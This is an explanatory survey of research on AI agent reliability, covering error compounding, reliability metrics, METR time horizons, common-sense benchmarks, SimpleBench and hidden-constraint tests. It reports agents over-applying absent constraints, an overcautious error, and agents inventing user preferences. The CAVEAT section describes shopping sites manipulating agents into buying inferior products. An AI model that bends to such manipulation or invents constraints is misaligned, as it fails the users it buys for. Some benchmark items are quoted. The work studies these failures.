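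## Robustness of AI agents over long tasks and in changing conditions

An agent that pays an invoice has to open the file, find the supplier in a database, match the invoice to an order, enter the amount and approve the payment. A longer job can take hundreds of steps like these, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Agents therefore need much lower error rates than models that answer single questions. They also have to cope with tools that fail, instructions in unfamiliar wording and websites that promote the wrong product.

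### How small errors add up

If every step has to succeed, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on another, the probability of finishing the whole task is

P = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% increases its chance of completing 100 steps to 90%, but would raise its score on a benchmark of single steps by less than one percentage point.

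The formula treats every mistake as final, which makes it too pessimistic about agents that notice and repair their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If e is the error rate per step and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes the task 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none.

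An agent can repair a mistake only if it finds the mistake while it can still undo it. Code that crashes gives a clear signal, but a payment to the wrong supplier may look normal until the right supplier complains. One mistake can also lead to others. An agent that misreads the instructions at the start can get every later step wrong, however carefully it carries out each one.

### Separating reliability from accuracy

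An agent's average success rate doesn't show how it behaves when a tool breaks, or how much damage it does when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure these separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drawing on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how little harm the agent does when it fails.

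Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench is the customer-service test, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

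Each agent attempted every task five times. To test the agents under changed conditions, the researchers then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. In other runs, tools failed at random with a probability of 20%, or returned data with renamed fields and different date formats.

The main measure of consistency is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, so C, unlike pass^k, gives credit for repeated failure as well as repeated success. One failure in five runs lowers the task's score to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

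For robustness, the researchers divided accuracy under the changed conditions, A′, by ordinary accuracy, A:

R = min(A′/A, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% under the changed conditions scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better, which would usually be luck.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Confidence calibration is the agreement between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. That is not always enough to be useful. Suppose an agent gets 70% of invoices right and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but a bookkeeper with time to check only a third of the invoices would have no idea which to pick. The bookkeeper needs the agent to give higher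 confidence to the invoices it got right, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. One score combines the two:

B = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent in the example scores 0.79. If it had been 95% confident on the invoices it got right and 20% confident on those it got wrong, it would have scored 0.99 with the same accuracy.

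The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The safety score is reported separately and equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that caused a catastrophe on 1% of its tasks and behaved perfectly on the rest would get 0.99 for safety, which would look excellent if averaged with the other scores.

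### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved slightly, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured customer-service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, and many scored close to the maximum. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, although the newest models did modestly better, and some models were far more sensitive to wording than others. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than paraphrased instructions. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, so the agent knows it has to try something else, whereas an agent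 that misunderstands an instruction gets no such message. Some of the paraphrases GPT-4o wrote may also have changed the meaning slightly, in which case a different result would not be a failure of robustness.

Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Newer agents were therefore better at estimating their overall success rate, but on open-ended work they were often no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

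The newest models also broke fewer rules in τ-bench, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. A language model judged these violations, so the counts depend partly on its accuracy.

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

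### Problems with the consistency measure

The formula suggests another explanation. An agent that fails a task on all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1 for that task, so a small model can look consistent because many of the tasks are far too hard for it. A better model that solves one of those tasks on three runs out of five scores 0.04 on it, though most users would still prefer the better model.

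A model's accuracy also limits how low its consistency score can go. If a is its average accuracy over all the tasks, then

C ≥ (2a − 1)²

At 50% accuracy, consistency (C) can be anything from 0 to 1. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at 98% at least 0.92. Consistency can therefore fall while a model is starting to solve hard tasks and rise again once it has nearly mastered them. A flat trend over two years could include both effects.

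Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. The second point is right and is a good reason to measure consistency. But the formula makes consistency depend on accuracy even when accuracy is well below 100%, so the two are less separate than the paper suggests. Robustness is less closely tied to accuracy, because an agent can be nearly perfect under ordinary conditions and still do badly when they change. However, because robustness is measured as a ratio, an agent that succeeds on only 10% of tasks under both conditions gets a perfect score.

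The test settings may also have hidden some progress. To reduce randomness, the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their default randomness, which would tend to make them look less consistent than older models. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning ones.

Two benchmarks are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general. There are 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points. On each benchmark, the researchers connected every model to its tools through the same software, and different software might have given different results. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study can't show how consistent the models of late 2026 are.

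### Shopping on sites that steer the buyer

Website owners can also deliberately change an agent's conditions to sell something. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine imitation marketplaces for things like groceries, lodging and second-hand goods. A user might ask for the lightest laptop with the longest battery life under $1,000. In every task, exactly one product meets all the requirements and is best on every preference, and the agent gets credit only for buying it.

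Each task comes in two versions. The control presents the products neutrally. The other version uses eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, rankings that favour certain products, urgent messages about low stock, and extra costs that appear only late in the purchase. The request, the products and the final prices are the same in both. The site never promotes the best product.

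On the 52 standard tasks, agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of the control runs but only 17.3% of the runs with sales techniques. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

The researchers looked more closely at the 20 general-retail tasks. Sol, still on the low reasoning setting, succeeded in every control run. Sponsored listings alone cut its success rate to 63.3%, and all eight techniques together cut it to 51.7%. On the high reasoning setting, it succeeded in 90.0% of runs with all eight techniques. If its control score stayed at 100%, the extra reasoning reduced the gap between the control runs and the runs with all eight techniques from 48 points to 10.

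Newer models also did better without extra reasoning. On the low reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 bought the best product in this shop in 11.7% of runs when the sales techniques were on, while GPT-5 never did. Larger models did better within the GPT-5.6 family, where Sol scored 51.7% and the smaller Luna and Terra scored 0% and 11.7%. These comparisons are good evidence that part of the robustness gap closes as models become more capable. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 only up to the medium setting, where it scored 50.0%. It scored about the same, 48.3%, on the high setting.

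The gains from reasoning also did not carry over to a harder set of five tasks with a larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages of search results. On its high setting, Sol bought the best product in 90.0% of control runs but in none of the 50 runs with sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements.

Some of this drop reflects the extra work of searching as well as poor resistance to sales techniques. The facts about the products don't change, but they take longer to find when the site lists the best product deep in the results. Many human shoppers would also stop on the first page. A site that used all eight techniques and never promoted the best product would be harsher than most real shops, so the 17.3% does not estimate how agents do in ordinary online shopping.

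A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of a failure of robustness. The researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. They had already rejected the product on its merits, so difficulty finding a better one can't explain the change.

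Agents could go wrong without any pressure from the site. In one test on the large catalogue, Li and colleagues swapped the order of two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Of the products it had inspected, Sol usually bought the one that was best on whichever preference came first. It did this in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The agents often wrote that the user cared more about the first preference, although nothing in the request indicated this.

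Li and colleagues then gave the agents a procedure that required them to establish what the user wanted before browsing and to verify their choice before buying. This raised Sol's score on the large catalogue from 0% to 80.0%, so Sol could evidently do the search but had not been doing it unprompted. With the same procedure, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored only 4.2% on a set of standard tasks, which rose to 22.9% after further training on examples of the procedure. A procedure therefore helps most when the model can already carry it out.

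### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, regardless of how long the agent takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation tests each agent on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It can be written as

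P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which P(t) is 50%. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which P(t) is 80%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Extending the curve behind these figures to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure therefore only roughly illustrates how quickly the manageable task length shrinks when a user needs near-certainty.

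The simple compounding formula, which assumes the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, does not fit these results. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual figure was much shorter, which suggests that some fairly short tasks were hard for GPT-5 and some long ones were easy.

METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would get the same result all six times on only 3% of tasks. Many of GPT-5's failures on long tasks must therefore have come from tasks it could not do at all rather than from chance errors.

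Horizons have grown quickly since then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR initially put that model's 80% horizon at just over an hour, more than double GPT-5's, although it had changed its set of tasks between the two estimates.

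That increase means agents have become more reliable in the everyday sense, since a user could give them longer tasks and still expect four in five to succeed. It is compatible with the flat consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, because METR measures how often runs succeed, while the consistency score measures how often they agree with each other.

The exact horizons are less certain than their growth rate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed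 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate could have changed its horizon a lot.

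In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

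*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam compared 80% horizons projected for particular models with horizons he found in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the projected horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the ratios could be wrong even if METR's measurements are sound. The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the people who set the human times were new to them. An engineer who already knows a company's code would do the same job faster, which makes the task shorter by METR's definition but no easier for the agent.

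## What common-sense benchmarks predict

An agent can cope with broken tools and reworded instructions and still make a bad decision because it ignores something everybody knows. Computer scientists have tried to give machines this everyday knowledge since the 1950s, with little progress for most of that time.

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker. It would store facts as logical sentences and work out the obvious consequences of any statement it was given. His example was a man at his desk at home who needs to get to the airport. To conclude that he should walk to his car and drive, the program needs the facts that the car is at home, that people can walk short distances, and that cars can reach airports. People rarely write such facts down because everyone knows them. There are also many of them, and the program has to find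 the few that are relevant to the problem.

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common-sense knowledge called the Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, since both sentences have the same structure. A program that always picks the trophy gets one of the two right. To get both, it apparently has to know that an object must be smaller than the thing it goes into.

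### From schemas to large tests

Experts wrote the original schemas by hand and produced only a few hundred. In 2019 and 2020, researchers built four much larger multiple-choice benchmarks, with tens of thousands of questions each:

- WinoGrande has sentences like Winograd's. If Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, which of them had less time to get ready for school?
- HellaSwag describes an everyday scene and offers four continuations. A woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. The right continuation is that she gets it wet and it runs off again, not that she climbs into a bathtub with it.
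- Social IQA is about people's motives and reactions. Someone who has just spilled a meal on the floor will probably want to mop it up.
- Physical IQA is about using objects, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with an empty bottle.

WinoGrande and HellaSwag used programs to filter out questions whose wording revealed the answer, or wrong answers whose wording showed they were wrong. At first this made the tests hard for models. The best one scored below 50% on HellaSwag in 2019, while people scored above 95%. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people score about 94%.

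High scores are useful to someone choosing a model only if they indicate how it will do on other tasks that need common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this property, called predictive validity, for all four benchmarks. They also tested a repaired version of each, because researchers had found ambiguous questions, unreliable answer keys and misleading cues in the originals.

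### Testing the tests

Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models with downloadable weights and between 1 and 72 billion parameters, from six families: Pythia, OPT, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They ran each model on the four original benchmarks, the four repaired ones, eight further tasks that require unstated knowledge, and three control tests. The controls covered grammar (parts of BLiMP), mathematics and logic (parts of MMLU-Redux), and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

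The models did not write any answers. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable each model found every answer option, averaged over the option's tokens so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage, and counted the most probable option as its choice. In four of the eight tasks the same labels recur from question to question, and a model may favour a common label whatever the question is. For those tasks they used this score:

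score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | N/A)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of label y after the real question x, and p(y | N/A) is its probability when "N/A" replaces the question. Suppose a model gives "happy" a probability of 10% after the real question and 8% after "N/A", and gives "resentful" 3% and 0.5%. The question makes "resentful" six times as probable but "happy" only 1.25 times as probable, so "resentful" counts as the model's answer.

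### Repairing the questions did not improve prediction

The researchers compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Three of the repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. One of the three, GoldenSwag, has only about 1,500 questions, compared with HellaSwag's 10,000.

The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans helped create. The correlation with a task about false beliefs was 0.88 for WinoGrande but only 0.35 for WinoWhat. For the other three pairs, there was no reliable evidence that repairs improved prediction.

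The repairs may still have been useful. Removing a faulty question on which every model loses a point doesn't change their order, so it won't improve predictions about which model is best, but it could give a more accurate estimate of how often each model makes mistakes.

### A narrow set of predictions

The eight tasks cover social understanding, implied meaning, and the timing and physical consequences of events. In a typical false-belief question, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and her flatmate moves them while she is out. The correct answer is that Anna will look in the drawer, because she doesn't know the keys have moved. In the tasks on implied meaning, a model might have to recognise that "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, or that "it's cold in here" can be a request to close the window.

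The table shows how well the common-sense scores helped predict results for a model family that the researchers had left out when fitting their formula. They measured accuracy on every task and macro-F1 on every task except TimeDial. Macro-F1 gives each answer label equal weight, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common label.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Useful prediction? |
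|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone wrongly believes | about 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events is plausible | about 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | Yes, but weaker |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating | about 121 | Macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 | Macro-F1 only |
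| TimeDial | Which time fits a conversation | 60 | Accuracy only |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker is using | about 100 | No |

The benchmarks were also a poor guide to which model was best. The top three models on a common-sense benchmark and the top three on one of the tasks typically had at most one model in common. Measured by accuracy, models moved about six places on average between the two rankings, compared with 7.7 if the task rankings had been random. For Implicature, some of the correlations were negative, so models that scored higher on those benchmarks tended to do worse on the task.

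Some of these failures may come from the tasks. CEI has only 31 questions, so a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The ranking of models on CEI therefore depends heavily on chance, and no benchmark could predict it reliably.

### Separating common sense from general ability

Even a strong correlation may only show that better models do better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans found that scores on the mathematics and logic questions in MMLU-Redux also predicted the false-belief results. They used two methods to check whether the common-sense scores improved the prediction.

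The first was partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after accounting for other factors. Accounting for age, for example, should remove most of the link between children's shoe size and vocabulary. The researchers predicted each model's rank on a benchmark and on a task from its size, its family and its control scores. They then checked whether models that ranked higher than predicted on the benchmark also did so on the task.

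No relationship was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some estimates were large, especially for HellaSwag and TRIP. But the analysis had to allow for six families, size and control scores with only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

The second method, leave-one-family-out testing, checks whether a formula works on unfamiliar models. The researchers fitted a formula to five families, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been the one left out. If they had held out single models instead, the formula could have done well just by learning what Llama models are like. They compared a formula that used only size and control scores with others that also used common-sense scores. The measure of success was

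R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a model's actual score on the task, ŷᵢ is its predicted score and ȳ is the models' average score. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect. Zero means they were no better than predicting the average score for every model, and a negative value means they were worse.

Adding common-sense scores raised R² for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. Gevers and Daelemans treat these figures as descriptive because there are only six families. The gains are also somewhat overstated, because 0.48 and 0.45 each come from the best of the formulas that included common-sense scores.

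The improvements don't prove that the benchmarks measure common sense separately from general ability. An R² of −0.28 means that size and control scores predicted the false-belief results less accurately than using the average result for every model would have. Small models from 2022 probably do little better than guessing on graduate-level science or abstract algebra, so those controls would barely distinguish between them. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are easier and may just be better measures of general ability for models this weak.

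If the benchmarks measured separate skills, Social IQA should have predicted the social tasks especially well, and Physical IQA the physical ones. Overall, benchmarks correlated more weakly with matching tasks than with mismatched ones, although the physical tasks fitted the expected pattern somewhat better. The four original benchmarks ranked the models in almost the same order, with an average correlation equivalent to about 0.92, so they couldn't make very different predictions.

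Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks. In all of them, a model picks the option that fits a described situation, whereas implied meaning depends more on the conversation and the speaker's intentions. If so, some of what carries over from the benchmarks to these tasks may be skill with this type of question.

All 23 models came out between 2022 and 2024. Gevers and Daelemans scored them by probability because this method treats every model alike and avoids the problems of grading free text, but it gives a model no chance to reason before it answers. Their results are good evidence that a high HellaSwag score doesn't prove broad common sense, but they don't show how much common sense the models of late 2026 have.

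### SimpleBench and the human baseline

SimpleBench covers recent models. It has a little over 200 multiple-choice questions, with six options each, about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. In one of the few public examples, Beth is frying an egg and puts four ice cubes in the pan in the first minute, five in the second, some in the third and none in the fourth, an average of five a minute. The question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, although the arithmetic gives 11 cubes added in the third minute and 20 in total.

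In an early version of the *Simple Bench* website, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained wrote that people could score over 90% while leading models got less than 50%. The developers later set the human baseline at 83.7%, the average score of nine people. SimpleBench listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and, in a later update, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. The model scores are averages over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, so they don't measure whether a model is right every time.

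By June 2026 the gap had almost closed. Doroshenko recorded Claude Fable taking the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) describes a September 8 copy of the leaderboard in which Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 86.6%, while GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra had 83.6%. The developers of SimpleBench have since struck out their statement that people outperform every tested model, as well as the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

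The human baseline is too imprecise to show that the best models have overtaken people. Nine people each answered 25 questions, giving 225 answers for the 204 questions in the technical report that Tabbit describes, so most questions had an answer from only one person. With so few answers, the human baseline of 83.7% has a margin of error of at least five points either way, which is larger than Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points. The leaderboard also listed a highest human score of 95.4%, which no model had reached. It is safer to conclude that the best models now do about as well as these nine people did.

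That is still a large change from o1-preview's 41.7%. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation because SimpleBench's developers have published only ten, but model developers could have trained their models on similar puzzles. Gevers and Daelemans did not study SimpleBench, so their results don't show how well its scores predict performance on other common-sense tasks.

The test also helps models by telling them in its standard prompt to pick "the most realistic answer" and by always including that answer among the six options. The comparison with people is reasonably fair in this respect, since they also knew there might be tricks and had about three minutes for each question. But someone who asks how to get a birthday cake across town does not warn the model that there is a catch.

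## Questions that turn on an unstated fact

In February 2026, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The short distance makes walking attractive, but the car has to be at the car wash. An unstated fact like this, which rules out an otherwise attractive answer, is a hidden constraint.

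In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models and required each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose to drive. Over ten tries each, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 were right on some tries, and 33 were never right. Ten tries is still a small number, since a model that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

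The newest and most expensive models did not always do best. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old budget model, was always right, while GPT-5.2 never was. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on its first try, on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the ten later tries it gave the same reason but recommended walking every time.

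When 10,000 people answered the question in an online poll, just 71.5% correctly chose to drive, though some of those who answered wrongly may have clicked without thinking. Only seven of the 53 models did better than the people polled.

The question has also become too well known to be a clean test. In *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models by Opper, which hosted both tests, 36 of the 49 votes were still for walking. But in an Opper poll with different wording, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and cited published accounts of the car-wash test.

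### Asking the question with and without the constraint

Even when a model has never seen the question, a correct answer doesn't show why the model chose it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. To find out which, a tester can ask how to get to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that considered whether the car was needed will now recommend walking, while one that learned the safe answer will still recommend driving.

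Li and colleagues therefore write each question in two versions. The constraint applies in the Active version, and a small edit removes it in the Removed version. For the birthday cake that has to get across town, the edit could be to replace the cake with a scarf, which makes cycling the better choice. In one of their own pairs, they change "couch" to "lamp", because a person can carry a lamp. They then measure selectivity, which is how far the model's choice changes when the constraint is removed:

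S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious action, the one that respects the constraint, in the Active version, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action in the Removed version, where that action is no longer the better choice. A perfect model has an S of 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action answers every Active question correctly but has an S of 0.

Two errors are possible. Over-activation is applying a constraint that isn't there, and its rate is p_R. Under-activation is missing a constraint that is there, as in the car-wash case, and its rate is 1 − p_A.

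Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in 100% of Active cases and 18% of Removed ones, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A test made up only of Active questions would have given it a perfect score. Its accuracy over both versions, which equals (1 + S)/2, was 91%. The difference between the two scores depends on which error is more common:

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = (over-activation − under-activation)/2

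For Opus 4.6, that is (0.18 − 0)/2, or nine percentage points.

Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, but someone who walks to the car wash has to go home for the car. A user who mainly wants to avoid the second error might reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 to a model with slightly higher selectivity.

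### How distance competes with the constraint

Li and colleagues also tested how the constraint affects the choice as the distance changes. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they could read the models' probabilities directly. They gave each model the question and, without letting it write anything first, compared the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

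A positive s favours walking. At an s of 2, the model assigns "walk" about seven times the probability of "drive". The researchers tested 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, first for a trip to the car wash and then for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

A model that let the constraint settle the matter would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its curve would be flat and below zero. No model's curve looked like that. The car-wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop curve, only lower down:

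s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is the shift due to the constraint, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. For six of the seven models, the shift was too small to overcome the preference for walking short distances. The distance at which they switched to driving ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still favoured walking when the car wash was two kilometres away.

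The larger GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but the constraint had no unusual influence on it. Its average shift was −2.5, close to the −2.0 of GPT-OSS-20B. It was right about the car wash largely because it leans towards driving anyway. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it preferred walking only weakly, with an s of 0.9 compared with 4.6 to 26.7 for the other models, so a small shift was enough to push its score below zero.

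The shift is only roughly constant. For the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, it was −8.8 at 10 metres and −4.9 on average. Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop, but the tyre shop is a doubtful example. They count driving there on a flat tyre as the right answer, although their own list of constraints rules out driving on a flat tyre.

A model's first inclination can also differ from the answer it gives after reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only one time in ten. That test used a slightly different distance and wording, so the reasoning may not explain all of the difference. Still, the sweep can't be used to predict what these models would tell a user.

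### Which constraints models miss

To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test and ran it on 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, one of five kinds of constraint applies:

- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot.
- Validity: a necessary condition isn't met.
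- Scope: the business doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repairs at a petrol station.
- Procedure: a required step is missing or the timing is wrong, as when a shop is closed.

On average, the models answered 84.2% of these prompts correctly. Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, with an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds. In 19 scenarios, the researchers varied how strongly the wording favoured the tempting wrong answer, for instance by making the car wash closer. Average accuracy was 84% with the weakest wording and 70% with the strongest.

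The 500-prompt test also has versions without the constraint, on which most models did worse. But these versions differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint could have changed the answers. Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of prompts that differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each prompt, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better action for both prompts and the edit reversed their choice.

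Ten models answered every CORE-100 question seven times by choosing between two options. The table gives the results for six of them:

| | Cautious when necessary (p_A) | Cautious when unnecessary (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
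| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so testing them only on Active questions would have made each look better than it was. It would also have changed their ranking, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first on Active questions but fourth on selectivity.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human figure of 0.867, but its margin of error, from 0.82 to 0.92, includes that figure, so it may not be more selective than people. The human figure is also inflated, because the raters' own answers decided which questions went into the benchmark. A new group of raters would probably agree with the answer key less often.

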